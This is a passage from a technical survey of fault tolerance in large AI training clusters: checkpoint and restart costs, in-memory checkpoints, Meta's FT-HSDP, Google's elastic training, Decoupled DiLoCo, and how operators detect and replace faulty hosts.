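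Epoch AI's estimate for spare machines is more solid. A cluster of a million GPUs would lose one node every three minutes, or 480 a day. If technicians can replace a node within a day, 480 spares, less than 0.4% of the cluster, are enough.

### Adding the restart time

The larger problem with the two-term formula is that it ignores the time between a failure and the moment training resumes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GoCkpt*, include the time needed to load a checkpoint. If R stands for the whole restart, the time lost per hour of useful training is

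P = c/T + T/(2M) + R/M,

and the share of clock time lost is P/(1 + P). The new term does not depend on T, so the best interval stays the same, and the lowest possible loss becomes

√(2c/M) + R/M.

M is inversely proportional to the size of the cluster. A cluster with four times as many GPUs therefore loses twice as much time to saves and repeated work, but four times as much to restarts. Restarts become the larger loss when M falls below R²/(2c).

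In a note to its article, Epoch AI estimates R, the restart time, at about five minutes for the Llama 3 run. A save writes only one copy of the model, but at a restart each of the run's 128 replicas had to read one, at a total of 2 TB per second. If a restart takes five minutes and a save takes 2.43 seconds, restarts are the larger loss whenever M is below 5.1 hours. At Epoch AI's failure rate, that is true of any cluster with more than about 9,700 GPUs, including the one that trained Llama 3.

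The following table uses the same failure rate and the best interval in each case. Losses are percentages of useful training time, so they can exceed 100%.

| GPUs | Time between failures | Saves and repeated work, storage checkpoints | Saves and repeated work, GPU-memory copies | Restarts of 5 minutes | Restarts of 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 2.1% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
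| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5.2% | 1.9% | 17% | 3.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 16% | 6.0% | 167% | 33% |

With storage checkpoints and five-minute restarts, a million GPUs would spend about 35% of their time on useful training. This estimate is optimistic because another machine would often fail during the restart at this size. The ten-minute restarts that Salpekar and colleagues report near 100,000 GPUs would double the figures in the five-minute column.

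On the much smaller Korean cluster, the two kinds of loss are already similar in size. A 33-minute load every 56.2 hours takes up 1.0% of the time, slightly more than the run could have saved by choosing the best checkpoint interval. A restart takes longer than the load alone, because someone first has to find the fault and replace the machine.

Copies in GPU memory would also shorten the loading, because a replacement GPU could read its 4 GB from another GPU in about a tenth of a second. But the operator would still have to detect the failure, bring in a spare host, start the software and reconnect the GPUs. To keep the restart term at 10%, all of this can take no more than three minutes with 100,000 GPUs, or 18 seconds with a million. Better hardware would relax these limits somewhat. At the rate of Meta's later job, which had one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, every restart figure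 in the table would be about 40% lower.

Epoch AI is therefore probably right that writing checkpoints won't limit the size of clusters. Its broader claim about hardware failures depends on either much faster restarts or a way to keep most of the cluster training while one part recovers.

### Checkpoints in host memory

In 2024, Epoch AI knew of only one developer, Google, that had demonstrated storing checkpoints in the memory of other machines. ByteDance has since used a similar method in production. According to Wan and colleagues, its system saves a checkpoint after every step and reduces training speed by less than 0.9%.

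Each GPU copies its share of the model and optimizer state to its own host's memory and sends a second copy to another host in the cluster. It does this during the forward and backward passes, when the network and the PCIe bus are partly idle. The software splits the data into small chunks and sends them between training messages. The GPU updates its weights only after the copy in its own host's memory is complete, so a checkpoint never mixes old and new values. Two buffers in host memory alternate, so one can receive new data while the system sends the contents of the other.

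Wan and colleagues compared this system with two alternatives, saving a checkpoint after every step with all three. The smaller test used 2,048 GPUs and a model with 70 billion parameters, and the larger one used 16,384 GPUs and a model with 256 billion. Speeds are relative to training without checkpoints.

| Method | Pause per save, smaller test | Training speed | Pause per save, larger test | Training speed |
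|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary save that blocks training | 6.77 s | 40% | 12.98 s | 43% |
| Earlier in-memory system | 1.84 s | 70% | 0.18 s | 97% |
| ByteDance's system | 0.04 s | 99.2% | 0.02 s | 99.1% |

The GPUs were NVIDIA L20s, which are much slower than the chips in most large training clusters. Faster GPUs would finish each step sooner and leave less time for copying, so the overhead could differ. Saving after every step is also more frequent than necessary. The larger test's figures imply that each step took about ten seconds and that saving delayed it by roughly 0.09 seconds. With one failure every three hours, saving every four or five steps would be best, although this would gain only about half a percentage point.

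The copies have to be in places that are unlikely to fail together. When ByteDance's engineers can't quickly identify a broken machine, they remove its whole pipeline-parallel group, often eight machines of which only one or two are faulty. The system therefore stores each GPU's second copy on a machine outside all of that GPU's parallel groups. A restart then doesn't have to wait for remote storage, which ByteDance reaches over a slower network and which can also fail. ByteDance counted 1,104 errors in its distributed file system in three months.

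The *GoCkpt* system of Zhang and colleagues reduces the pause by copying a checkpoint to host memory in parts, over several training steps. The first part is out of date by the time the last arrives, so the GPUs also send the gradients from those steps. The host's processor uses them to bring every part to the same step. This cut interruptions by up to 86.7% compared with the best earlier transfer method and raised throughput by 4.8%.

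*TierCheck* (2026) keeps checkpoints in several tiers of storage and recovers from a different tier depending on what failed. On 16 GPUs, it recovered 3.6 to 6.9 times as fast as earlier systems after a software failure, but only 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast after the loss of a whole rack.

Copies in memory disappear if the whole site loses power, so operators still need checkpoints on disk or flash, but they can save these much less often. If such an outage happened once every 1,000 hours and each save delayed training by 18 seconds, the best interval between saves would be a little over three hours.

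## Can training continue while machines are being replaced?

Storing checkpoints in memory shortens only one part of a restart. ByteDance has focused on speeding up the other parts, while Meta and Google have built systems in which most accelerators keep working during a repair.

### What happens during a restart

Salpekar and colleagues timed the parts of a conventional restart at Meta on up to 98,000 GPUs.

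| Part of the restart | What happens | Time with about 98,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding replacements | The job returns all its GPUs to Meta's private cloud and requests a new set | up to 5 minutes, but much less with reserved spares |
| Rebuilding connections | NCCL reconnects the GPUs | about 200 seconds |
| Loading | Hosts start the training software, run health checks and load the checkpoint | little more than on smaller clusters |
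| First step | The software compiles code, sets up checkpointing and reads the first batches | about 200 seconds, compared with 20 for a normal step |

Rebuilding the connections takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about twelve times as long with six times as many, even after Meta modified NCCL to speed it up. A restart at the larger scale can last ten minutes. The connections and the first step together take nearly seven of those minutes, so loading the checkpoint faster would save little time. The timings are approximate because some parts vary a lot and Meta could not repeat such large experiments.

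If a cluster fails every 18 minutes and takes ten minutes to restart, it trains for the remaining 8 minutes, or 44% of the time. If it fails every 50 minutes, it trains 80% of the time.

Neither figure includes work repeated after a failure. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this loss from Meta's practice of writing a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps. At 20 seconds per step, a failure destroys 50 steps on average, or 16.7 minutes of work. A run that trained for only 8 minutes at a time would rarely reach its next checkpoint, 33 minutes after the last. But Meta uses the 100-step interval in its new system, which seldom needs those checkpoints. A conventional run would have to save much more often and could achieve 44% at most.

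### Faster restarts

ByteDance keeps a pool of tested machines ready. Software on each standby machine checks the hardware, installs the training environment and puts the machine into a low-power mode. Wan and colleagues size the pool by estimating each machine's daily failure rate and treating failures as independent, so the number of machines that fail together follows a binomial distribution. The pool is large enough for 99% of cases, which means four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. Replacing machines this way was up to 10.9 times as fast as sending the whole job back to the queue. If a switch failure takes out 32 machines, the system uses the four spares and has to request the other 28.

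Engineers also interrupt long runs to change the code. ByteDance's "hot updates" replace the code on the existing machines without rebuilding their software environment. On 16,384 GPUs, a job resumed 65 seconds after an update request, compared with 768 seconds when it went back to the queue. Urgent fixes stop the job immediately. Other changes wait up to 24 hours by default for the next failure, so that one restart can both recover the job and apply the update.

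ByteDance's dense model reached an effective training time of up to 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, although every interruption stopped the whole job. The run had 175 interruptions, including 20 manual restarts, or about one every 12 hours. A 3% loss is therefore about 22 minutes per interruption. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs were interrupted every 50 minutes and lost 22 minutes each time, it would lose 44% of its time. Restarting the whole job is good enough for about 10,000 GPUs, but a much larger cluster needs far shorter interruptions.

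*FFTrainer* describes a way to shorten several parts of the restart. The system detects failures through regular signals from each machine to a controller, rather than waiting for NCCL's timeout, which is ten minutes by default. After every step, each machine copies the state that exists nowhere else to a neighbour's memory. A replacement machine loads its state while it is still joining the network, whereas conventional software finishes connecting first. The replacement needs only two connections to other machines, one for data parallelism and one for pipeline parallelism. On 128 GPUs, recovery took 29 seconds, compared with about 1,000 seconds for conventional software.

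The PHOENIX system replaces a failed machine without ending the training job. It pauses the surviving processes, connects a spare machine and rebuilds the missing state from copies in other machines' memory. In tests by Xie and colleagues on up to 512 GPUs, recovery took about 40 seconds and the job repeated at most one training step.

A brief network fault or a contained memory error can crash the training program but leave the hardware working. At ByteDance, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, found that recovery from such a failure could take 88 seconds on 64 GPUs, even with spare machines and checkpoints in memory. Preparing the replacement process and loading its state took 35 seconds, and repeating lost work took 53. If failures came every 14 minutes on average, as Kokolis and colleagues projected for 131,072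 GPUs, spending 88 seconds on each would take up about 10.6% of the time.

Leto keeps the weights in GPU memory under the control of a separate process, so they survive a crash of the training program. A second copy of the program is kept ready on the same GPUs, with its network connections already in place. In tests on up to 72 GPUs, recovery was 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as with the best checkpointing systems. If the hardware needs a reset or replacement, Leto has to restart from an ordinary checkpoint.

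FFTrainer, PHOENIX and Leto were all tested at small scale. Reconnecting Meta's 98,000 GPUs took longer than an entire recovery in any of those tests, so the recovery times they reported are unlikely to hold on the largest clusters.

### How Meta isolates a failure

Meta's method, fault-tolerant hybrid-sharded data parallelism (FT-HSDP), builds on the hybrid sharding described earlier. Each replica contains thousands of GPUs. If one GPU fails, its whole replica stops, but the others continue. A failure during step 99 would proceed as follows:

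1. The other replicas wait for the missing gradients. After 60 seconds, a timeout tells the software that something has failed.
2. Some GPUs may have finished the gradient exchange and others not. In each surviving replica, one process checks whether all the replica's GPUs have finished. If they have, the replica updates its weights and moves on to step 100. Otherwise, its GPUs discard the gradients and retry step 99. Their weights have not changed, so there is nothing to undo.
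3. The replicas agree through a shared service on which of them are healthy, and the all-reduce continues without the failed one.
4. The failed replica receives new machines and restarts while the others train.
5. Suppose the replica is ready when the others are about to train step 200. It copies the weights and optimizer state from the end of step 199 from healthy replicas. The copies travel through host memory, separately from the gradient traffic.
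6. At the end of step 200, the healthy replicas contribute their gradients and the returning replica contributes zeros. Adding zeros doesn't change the sum, so all replicas make the same update and have identical weights. They train step 201 together.

The check in step 2 keeps the GPUs within a replica consistent, but one replica may finish training step 99 while another has to retry it. The replica that falls behind then catches up the same way a returning replica does. This takes less computation than making every replica repeat the step.

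An NCCL all-reduce cannot easily add or remove members, because NCCL fixes the group at the start and runs most of the communication on the GPUs. GPUs are poorly suited to complicated decisions, such as which errors to retry. Meta therefore wrote its own all-reduce, in which the host's CPU manages connections, limits the data in transit and handles errors, while the GPUs still move the data and add up the gradients. In tests with 2 to 16 GPUs, the speed of Meta's version ranged from 7% below NCCL's to 3% above, and it used two of each H100's 132 multiprocessors instead of four. Meta still uses NCCL within each replica.

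The software also records every GPU's position in the training data after each step, so a returning replica resumes where it stopped, without skipping or repeating a batch. A replica that fails unusually often could therefore finish late, although Meta has rarely seen this.

Meta tested much of the software before the GPUs were available by emulating the job on ordinary processors. In the emulation, agreeing on which replicas were healthy took 9 seconds at a scale of 100,000 GPUs. Engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds, and the delay was later the same on the real cluster.

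### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Meta tested FT-HSDP once at full scale, with 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each in four buildings. It trained a dense model with several trillion parameters at about 450 trillion operations per second per GPU, the same speed as without FT-HSDP.

The engineers then killed one replica. The whole job stalled for about three minutes, roughly twice as long as they had expected. A system that prevents sudden changes in power use added 45 seconds, and a software bug added another 45. Afterwards, the other 11 replicas trained at their normal speed. When the failed replica returned, one step took two minutes instead of 20 seconds, partly because the replica's first step was slow.

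Salpekar and colleagues give the total stall as three minutes, but the measured delays add up to about 4 minutes 40 seconds. The total is close to three minutes only if the engineers' fixes remove both 45-second delays. The engineers fixed the bug and found a solution for the power system, but had not repeated the test.

With a failure every 18 minutes and a three-minute stall, the job would train for 15 minutes out of 18, or 83% of the time. The reported 80% is lower because repairing the replica still takes ten minutes. For the seven minutes after the stall, only 11 of the 12 replicas are training:

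(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%.

The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, but 11/18 would give an effective training time of 68%. With the measured stall, it would be about 72%. With a failure every 50 minutes, FT-HSDP with a three-minute stall would raise effective training time from 80% to 93%.

Most of the remaining loss comes from the stall, which stops the whole cluster for three minutes. Running without one replica for seven minutes lost only as much work as stopping the whole cluster for 35 seconds. Faster detection would therefore help more than faster repairs, and Meta plans to replace the 60-second timeout with its tool for finding faulty machines.

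### Continuing with fewer TPUs

Google has used a similar approach in production. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on the language models of that name, describes synchronous training on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, in more than one data centre. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. When this happened, the software removed the affected "slice" of chips and continued training on the rest. This is a form of elastic training, in which the number of accelerators can change during a run.

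Each change took tens of seconds, while waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more. The run kept about 97% of its throughput while a slice was recovering. That drop of about 3% is smaller than at Meta, where losing one of 12 replicas removes 8% of the GPUs. Google's engineers found the method relatively easy to build because a single program controls all the chips.

The TPUs spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the rest went into changing the number of slices, and the other half into rare cases in which the elastic method failed. About 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks to investigate problems with the model. Excluding these steps, which produced no lasting progress, gives an effective training time of about 89%.

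*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares the run with Gemini 1.0, which reached 97% by a similar measure on fewer chips. Elastic training therefore did not make up for all the extra failures on the larger system, although the two runs also used different generations of TPU.

Google's hardware also makes replacements easier to find. Since TPU v4, each pod has been built from cubes of 64 chips and 16 hosts, connected by optical circuit switches. These switches use tiny movable mirrors to direct light from one fibre to another, so a job can use any working cubes in the pod. In older pods, a job needed a block of neighbouring chips that all worked.

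A job on 2,048 chips needs 512 hosts. If each host is available 99.9% of the time, all 512 are available together only 60% of the time. A pod of Google's Ironwood TPUs has 144 cubes of 64 chips each, so it can run four such jobs on 128 cubes and keep 16 as spares.

### Loosely synchronised training

FT-HSDP and Google's elastic method still exchange gradients after every step, so a failure briefly stops every accelerator. DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, requires much less contact. It divides the cluster into M groups, called learners. Each begins with the same weights θ and trains on its own data for H steps, ending with slightly different weights θₘ. The learners then average their changes:

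Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ).

An outer optimizer uses Δ as a gradient to update the shared weights. The original purpose was to train across slow network links. But every learner had to finish its H steps before the update, so one failed learner could stop the rest.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. A synchroniser running on ordinary processors holds the shared weights. In the experiments, the researchers divided the model into 24 fragments and updated one per step, in rotation. Learners send their fragments in the background while they continue training. The synchroniser can proceed with fragments from just one learner, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text and none to missing learners.

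After a short interruption, a learner resumes with slightly outdated weights and receives new fragments as usual. After a long one, it copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner and then applies the updates that arrived during the copying. The healthy learners don't have to pause.

The researchers simulated failures for up to 2.4 million chips and replayed them during real training on thousands of chips. The next table shows the share of the cluster's time spent on useful work. The "one group" columns use ordinary data parallelism. The times between failures are calculated by assuming that each chip fails once a year.

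| Simulated chips | Time between failures | One group, not elastic | One group, elastic | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The simulation assumes a much higher failure rate than Meta recorded. Meta's later job had one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, or about one per GPU every 9.5 years. At that rate, a cluster would need about 1.4 million GPUs to be interrupted as often as the simulated cluster of 150,000 chips. The simulation also assumes that changing the number of active chips takes only tens of seconds. Ten-minute restarts would worsen all of these results, especially those for a single large group.

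Decoupled DiLoCo also keeps the original method's low bandwidth requirements. For a model with 5 billion parameters, one-second steps and two data centres, ordinary data parallelism needs a 104 Gb/s link to spend 90% of its time computing, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 1.7 Gb/s. Douillard and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, at about the same speed as in one data centre.

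Other recent work relaxes synchronisation differently. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a method with no central synchroniser. Each worker exchanges weights with only a few others at a time, so a slow machine mainly delays those workers. This works only if the software can skip or postpone failed exchanges. *LACCO* (2026), from November, hides DiLoCo's communication behind computation without using outdated weights, but leaves failures and stragglers to future work.

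### Extra memory and idle machines

With smaller replicas, a failure removes less capacity, but each GPU must store a larger share of the model and optimizer state. For example, a model with three trillion parameters at 12 bytes each would need 36 TB, or 4.4 GB per GPU in a replica of 8,192 GPUs. Halving the replica size would halve the capacity lost during a repair but double the storage needed to 8.8 GB per GPU. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas for now.

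It also moves some of the optimizer state to host memory. A GPU takes about 60 milliseconds to fetch 1 GB of this state, so fetching 4.4 GB would add roughly a quarter of a second to a 20-second step.

The number of idle spares depends on where a replacement machine can be located. ByteDance's four spares for 1,024 machines are 0.4% of the cluster. The Beam run kept two of the 18 hosts in every rack (11%) as spares, so that a replacement could join the rack's fast NVLink network. The 16 spare cubes in Google's example are also 11% of the pod. Google was already reserving some TPU v4 cubes as standbys when it trained Gemini Ultra, according to *Gemini* (2023). Effective training time usually covers only the accelerators in the job, so it leaves out idle spares.

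Redundancy requires far more computation. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns the same training data to several groups so that the gradients survive if one group fails. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, training finished 40–50% sooner than with traditional replication. But each step requires two to three times as much computation, so even without other losses, only a third to a half of it would contribute to the model, compared with an estimated 80% for FT-HSDP. This method therefore makes sense only where other forms of recovery are very slow.

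### Effects on the model

Restarting from an exact copy of the last completed step leaves the training process unchanged. Continuing with fewer replicas makes the batch smaller and the gradient estimate noisier. If one of 12 replicas is missing, each step uses about 8% less data.

Meta studied the effect of removing replicas during training on 256 GPUs, using models with three billion active parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The engineers began removing replicas after 200 billion tokens. In the harshest tests, they removed three at once for 4,000 steps, and did this twice in every 11,000 steps. The training loss fluctuated more while replicas were missing, but it returned to the normal curve. By the end, Salpekar and colleagues saw no distinguishable difference in the loss or on tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text.

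They recommend lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, when replicas are missing. Multiplying the rate by the square root of the share of healthy replicas reduced the fluctuations. With 11 of 12 replicas healthy, this lowers the rate by about 4%. The full-scale test was too short to show whether a model with trillions of parameters would recover equally well.

DiLoCo changes training more, because the learners' weights drift apart between updates. Douillard and colleagues trained a five-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with eight learners and failures simulated for 1.2 million chips. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on vision tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for a model trained with ordinary data parallelism and no failures.

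Other comparisons were less even. Without failures, DiLoCo models with two, five and nine billion parameters all scored slightly lower on vision than ordinary models of the same size. Using 16 learners instead of eight also reduced the two-billion-parameter model's quality somewhat. After further training to make the five-billion-parameter models more useful, the DiLoCo model that had gone through simulated failures scored higher than the ordinary model on a mathematics test (28.7 compared with 23.8) but lower on a test of general knowledge (18.3 compared with 21.4).

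Quality can suffer more when the synchroniser never waits for slower learners. The researchers tested this with eight learners on two generations of TPU and a two-billion-parameter model:

| Synchronisation rule | Useful time | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed as soon as one is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed with one, but wait briefly for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

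The brief wait uses time when the learners are computing anyway, so it recovers nearly all the lost quality without leaving any chips idle.

Outdated updates are another risk. *HeLoCo* (2026) explains that when each worker's update takes effect immediately, slow workers contribute changes based on old weights, which can make the model worse. It proposes correcting the direction of these changes. Decoupled DiLoCo limits the problem by capping how far behind a returning learner may be.

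Loose synchronisation also makes faults in the model harder to investigate, because small differences in timing determine which learners contribute to an update. Two runs with the same data can therefore end with different weights. Decoupled DiLoCo's software records the order of all exchanges and failures, which lets engineers replay a run and get exactly the same weights.

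## How are thousands of host machines kept healthy?

Spare machines and elastic training help only if operators can tell which machine to remove and have a working one to replace it. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight per host, has 12,500 hosts. Each host is a full computer with its own processors, disks, operating system and drivers, and a fault in any of these can stop a job even when all the accelerators still work.

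### What the host does during training

The host loads data, launches kernels and writes checkpoints, and it also takes part in network transfers. In NCCL, the GPU copies a small chunk of data into a buffer. Deng and colleagues explain that a thread on the host's processor then sends the chunk through the NIC and repeatedly checks whether the transfer is complete. If this thread is slow, it sends the GPU's data late.

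A host's CPU settings can slow training even when its GPUs are healthy. *Guard*, a paper by Amazon engineers, reports that poor settings reduced throughput by up to 15%. Servers normally vary the CPU's clock frequency with its load, but a fixed frequency gave faster and steadier training. Mixture-of-experts models also needed more CPU cores per job than dense models because they communicate more.

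The host also runs several layers of software that users rarely see. The operating system's kernel (not to be confused with GPU kernels) divides the processor and memory among programs. Drivers let it control the GPUs and NICs, and firmware runs inside components such as disks. Most servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection. It reads temperature and power sensors, and operators can use it to restart a host whose operating system no longer responds.

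### How a host fault stops healthy accelerators

In the 32,000-GPU job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, a firmware bug locked SSDs into read-only mode and caused a growing number of failures. Software that has to write to such a drive can fail even when all eight GPUs in the host work. Meta's automated system detected and removed the affected servers. Identical drives often run the same firmware, so one bug can affect many hosts. Adding spares won't fix the bug, but a firmware update can.

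The operating system also froze on some hosts. When it does, the thread that sends data through the NIC can stop too. The GPU may finish its calculation, but the result never reaches the rest of its group. Deng and colleagues found that such a stall can spread through a cluster within a few hundred milliseconds, so one frozen host can leave 32,000 working GPUs idle.

Most of Meta's kernel problems were temporary, and a reboot fixed them. Even so, kernel faults and system reboots together interrupted the job 77 times, more often than faulty GPU compute did.

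### From the first test to the return to service

New machines can have faults from the start. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a training system for newly introduced accelerators, reports that many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often while loading data or restoring a checkpoint, before any computation began. The engineers suspected that some hosts were already faulty, so they added a quick test and a comprehensive one. The scheduler now assigns jobs only to hosts that have passed.

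*Guard* describes "grey nodes", machines that pass two common tests but delay real training. The tests are a burn-in, which puts the GPUs under heavy load for a short time, and a brief NCCL test, which checks that they can exchange data. Some grey nodes had cooling problems. In one comparison, a GPU at 77°C ran at 1.38 GHz, while one at 50°C ran at 1.93 GHz. Others drew 10–15% less power than average and did less work, although their clock frequencies looked normal.

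A broken NIC can also go unnoticed. According to *Guard*, when a GPU's NIC is down, NCCL may send that GPU's data through another GPU's NIC without raising an alert. The job still runs, but two GPUs share one NIC. This rerouting probably happens when a job starts, because most versions of NCCL can't move a transfer already under way to another NIC.

Amazon's system looks for grey nodes with tests that resemble training. It first tests each host alone, comparing the speed of its GPUs and the links between them. It then makes hosts exchange data, and *Guard* reports that pairs are often enough to expose a slow network path. During training, the system compares each host with others doing the same work. It keeps watching a host that is less than 10% slower, deals with a slowdown of about 10% at a checkpoint, and replaces a host immediately at 20%.

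ByteDance also checks its hosts during training, without putting any load on the GPUs. Wan and colleagues report that these checks detect an operating-system fault in 2 seconds, a lost or overheated GPU in 10 and a crashed NIC in 30. Without them, most of these faults would be detected only after a timeout of about ten minutes. If the evidence clearly points to one machine, the software stops the job and removes that machine at once. For network faults, it waits for repeated alerts, such as two within five minutes, because links often recover by themselves.

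At Amazon, a removed host goes into quarantine. If it still reports GPU or network errors, the system reboots it and reinstalls its drivers. If that fails, the system sets up the whole machine again. A host that recovers must pass the tests before rejoining the cluster, and operators replace one that doesn't.

Operators can use the error code to choose which repair to try first. On the Korean cluster, Lablup restarts only the training program after a contained memory error, resets the GPU after an NVLink error, and reboots the host when a GPU drops off the bus. Repairs can also fail for mundane reasons. After one hardware replacement on that cluster, nobody renewed the GPU software licences, so the repaired nodes couldn't rejoin and the training job failed to restart for hours.

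Tests can themselves cause faults. ByteDance once found that GPUs were running more slowly than intended because an NVIDIA diagnostic tool had removed a limit on their clock settings.

The results in *Guard* suggest that careful testing can be very valuable. Average step time fell from 17 to 10 seconds, which matches the reported 1.7-fold increase in MFU, and variation between runs fell from 20% to 1%. But another comparison gives an MFU of 5% with only the standard tests and 17% with the full system, a 3.4-fold increase, and the presentation doesn't explain the difference. An MFU of 5% is also so low that the cluster must have had serious problems at first. Operators of better-run clusters should expect smaller gains.

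### How Meta traces a stall to one machine

When a job hangs, nearly every GPU appears stuck. Meta's diagnostic tool works out which GPUs are waiting and which one they are all waiting for.

Suppose a job has four GPUs. A and B form one tensor-parallel group and C and D form another. After the tensor-parallel work, A exchanges gradients with C, and B exchanges gradients with D. D's host freezes just before D joins its tensor-parallel exchange with C. The GPUs are then in these states:

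| GPU | State |
|---|---|
| A | waiting for C in the first gradient exchange |
| B | waiting for D in the second gradient exchange |
| C | waiting for D in the tensor-parallel exchange |
| D | has not joined the tensor-parallel exchange |

The tool first draws a graph of the exchanges, with an arrow from each one to any exchange it is waiting for. Both gradient exchanges point to the tensor-parallel exchange between C and D, because C and D must finish it first. That exchange points to no other, so it is where the whole job is blocked. The tool then draws a second graph of the GPUs in that exchange. C points to D, and D points to no other GPU, so D's host is the suspect. The records also show whether D never joined or joined and then made no progress, which helps engineers decide what to look for.

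A job that is slow but still running needs a different method. The tool adds up the time each GPU spends in collective operations and looks for the GPU with the *shortest* total. Suppose three GPUs reach an exchange together, a fourth arrives two seconds later, and the exchange itself takes 0.1 seconds. The first three each spend 2.1 seconds in the operation, including the wait, while the late one spends only 0.1.

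The tool collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds, and a full analysis takes less than five seconds even for jobs on more than 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by causing about 1,500 failures in dozens of jobs. The tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. In the other 33 or so, it produced a short list that included the faulty server, usually because it couldn't distinguish a faulty sender from a faulty receiver.

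The test is strong evidence that the tool works on faults that stop a job completely. It doesn't show how well the tool finds slow machines, because every test failure stopped the job. It also doesn't show how well the tool handles unfamiliar faults on the largest jobs, because the engineers chose the failures themselves and each job used only hundreds of GPUs.

Deng and colleagues' system, Mycroft, records how much data each GPU has prepared, how much the NIC has sent and how much has arrived. If the first number stops rising, the GPU is a likely cause. If data are ready but not sent, the problem is probably in the host or its NIC. In production at ByteDance, Mycroft detected a problem within 15 seconds in 90% of cases and identified the GPU responsible within 20 seconds in 60%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Meta's 97.8%, because they include a time limit and come from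 faults that arose in real jobs.

### Removing a whole group of suspects

ByteDance often removes a whole parallel group instead of finding the exact machine at fault. When a job hangs, its software collects a stack trace from every training process, which lists the functions that process is in the middle of running. Most healthy processes should have the same trace, so the software treats the most common traces as healthy and the rest as outliers. It then looks for a parallel group that contains all the outliers and removes every machine in it.

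Wan and colleagues describe a hang in which the outliers belonged to a pipeline on six machines. The software removed all six, and spares took over. After several days of tests, engineers found that two of the six had defective GPU cores.

Removing some healthy machines can waste less GPU time than diagnosing a fault manually. On a 9,600-GPU job, an hour and a half of manual diagnosis would waste 14,400 GPU-hours, while removing eight machines with eight GPUs each for three days of testing takes 4,608 GPU-hours out of use. This comparison assumes that enough spares are ready. With ByteDance's four spares for 1,024 machines, removing a group of eight would leave the job waiting for four more.

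Stack traces also cover faults that Meta's method could miss, because they include the processes that load data and save checkpoints. But the stack-trace method works only if most machines are healthy and doing the same thing. In two large pretraining jobs, it resolved 24 incidents without human help.

Across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, removing a machine that routine checks had flagged resolved 32.5% of failures. Undoing a recent code change resolved another 9.2%, so the hosts are not always at fault when a job keeps failing.

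### Exclusions, warnings and retries on the Korean cluster

Operators can also keep suspect machines out of a job before it starts. On the Korean cluster, three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions from multi-node training over 73 days. If the scheduler had chosen nodes at random, any three would have accounted for about 5%. Operators often excluded a node deliberately by giving it a small job of its own.

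This doesn't mean that three nodes caused half the failures. A 60-node job always leaves three nodes out, so if operators keep the same three aside, those nodes account for most of the exclusions. None of the three appears in Lablup's list of ten GPU failures identified by error codes, and operators had excluded at least two of the three nodes for being slow. Another node failed three times in six weeks. Slowness and crashes may therefore be different problems, although an excluded node has fewer chances to crash during training.

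Excluding suspect machines also used up the reserve. The cluster had only three spare nodes, and these were often the suspect machines. If another node then failed, a 60-node job had to wait.

Replacing machines before they fail would be better, so Lablup searched for warning signs. It collected 751 measurements, such as temperatures, memory use and network traffic, and compared each failing node with the 59 others doing the same work. No single measurement stood out across the ten failures. The strongest signals differed even between two similar failures on the same node.

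Many signals also changed only at the moment of failure, which helps locate a fault but gives no warning. In one case, interrupts (requests for the processor's attention) fell from about 300,000 per half-minute to 100,000 or less when a GPU disconnected from the bus. Ten failures are too few to rule out that some combination of signals reliably predicts failure. With hundreds of measurements, a few will look abnormal by chance at any time.

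When a job failed, Lablup's software could restart it automatically after a ten-minute delay. Over the 73 days there were 12 chains of automatic retries, and four (33.3%) got training running again. Operators also started 104 sessions by hand, and 13 (12.5%) reached training. Lablup describes the automatic success rate as 2.7 times higher.

However, the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a chain includes many attempts while each manual session counts separately. The 12 chains contained 61 retries. If each successful chain had one successful retry, only 7% of retries worked, less than the manual rate. One chain failed 30 times in a row because the underlying problem remained.

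The better argument for automatic retries is that they also work at night and on weekends. Half of the manual restarts came within two minutes, but some took more than seven hours. The four successful automatic recoveries had a median downtime of 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for 17 manual ones. Four cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and retries may be more likely to succeed on simple faults.

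Failed retries also wasted about 17,000 GPU-hours, not the roughly 35 that Lablup reports. Lablup puts the loss at 2.7% of total training time, which is 35 of the 1,294 hours, but the job ran on 480 GPUs. Lablup suggests choosing the response by error code, so that the software retries after a temporary fault but alerts an operator when a GPU has dropped off the bus.

### Why two studies of stragglers blame different causes

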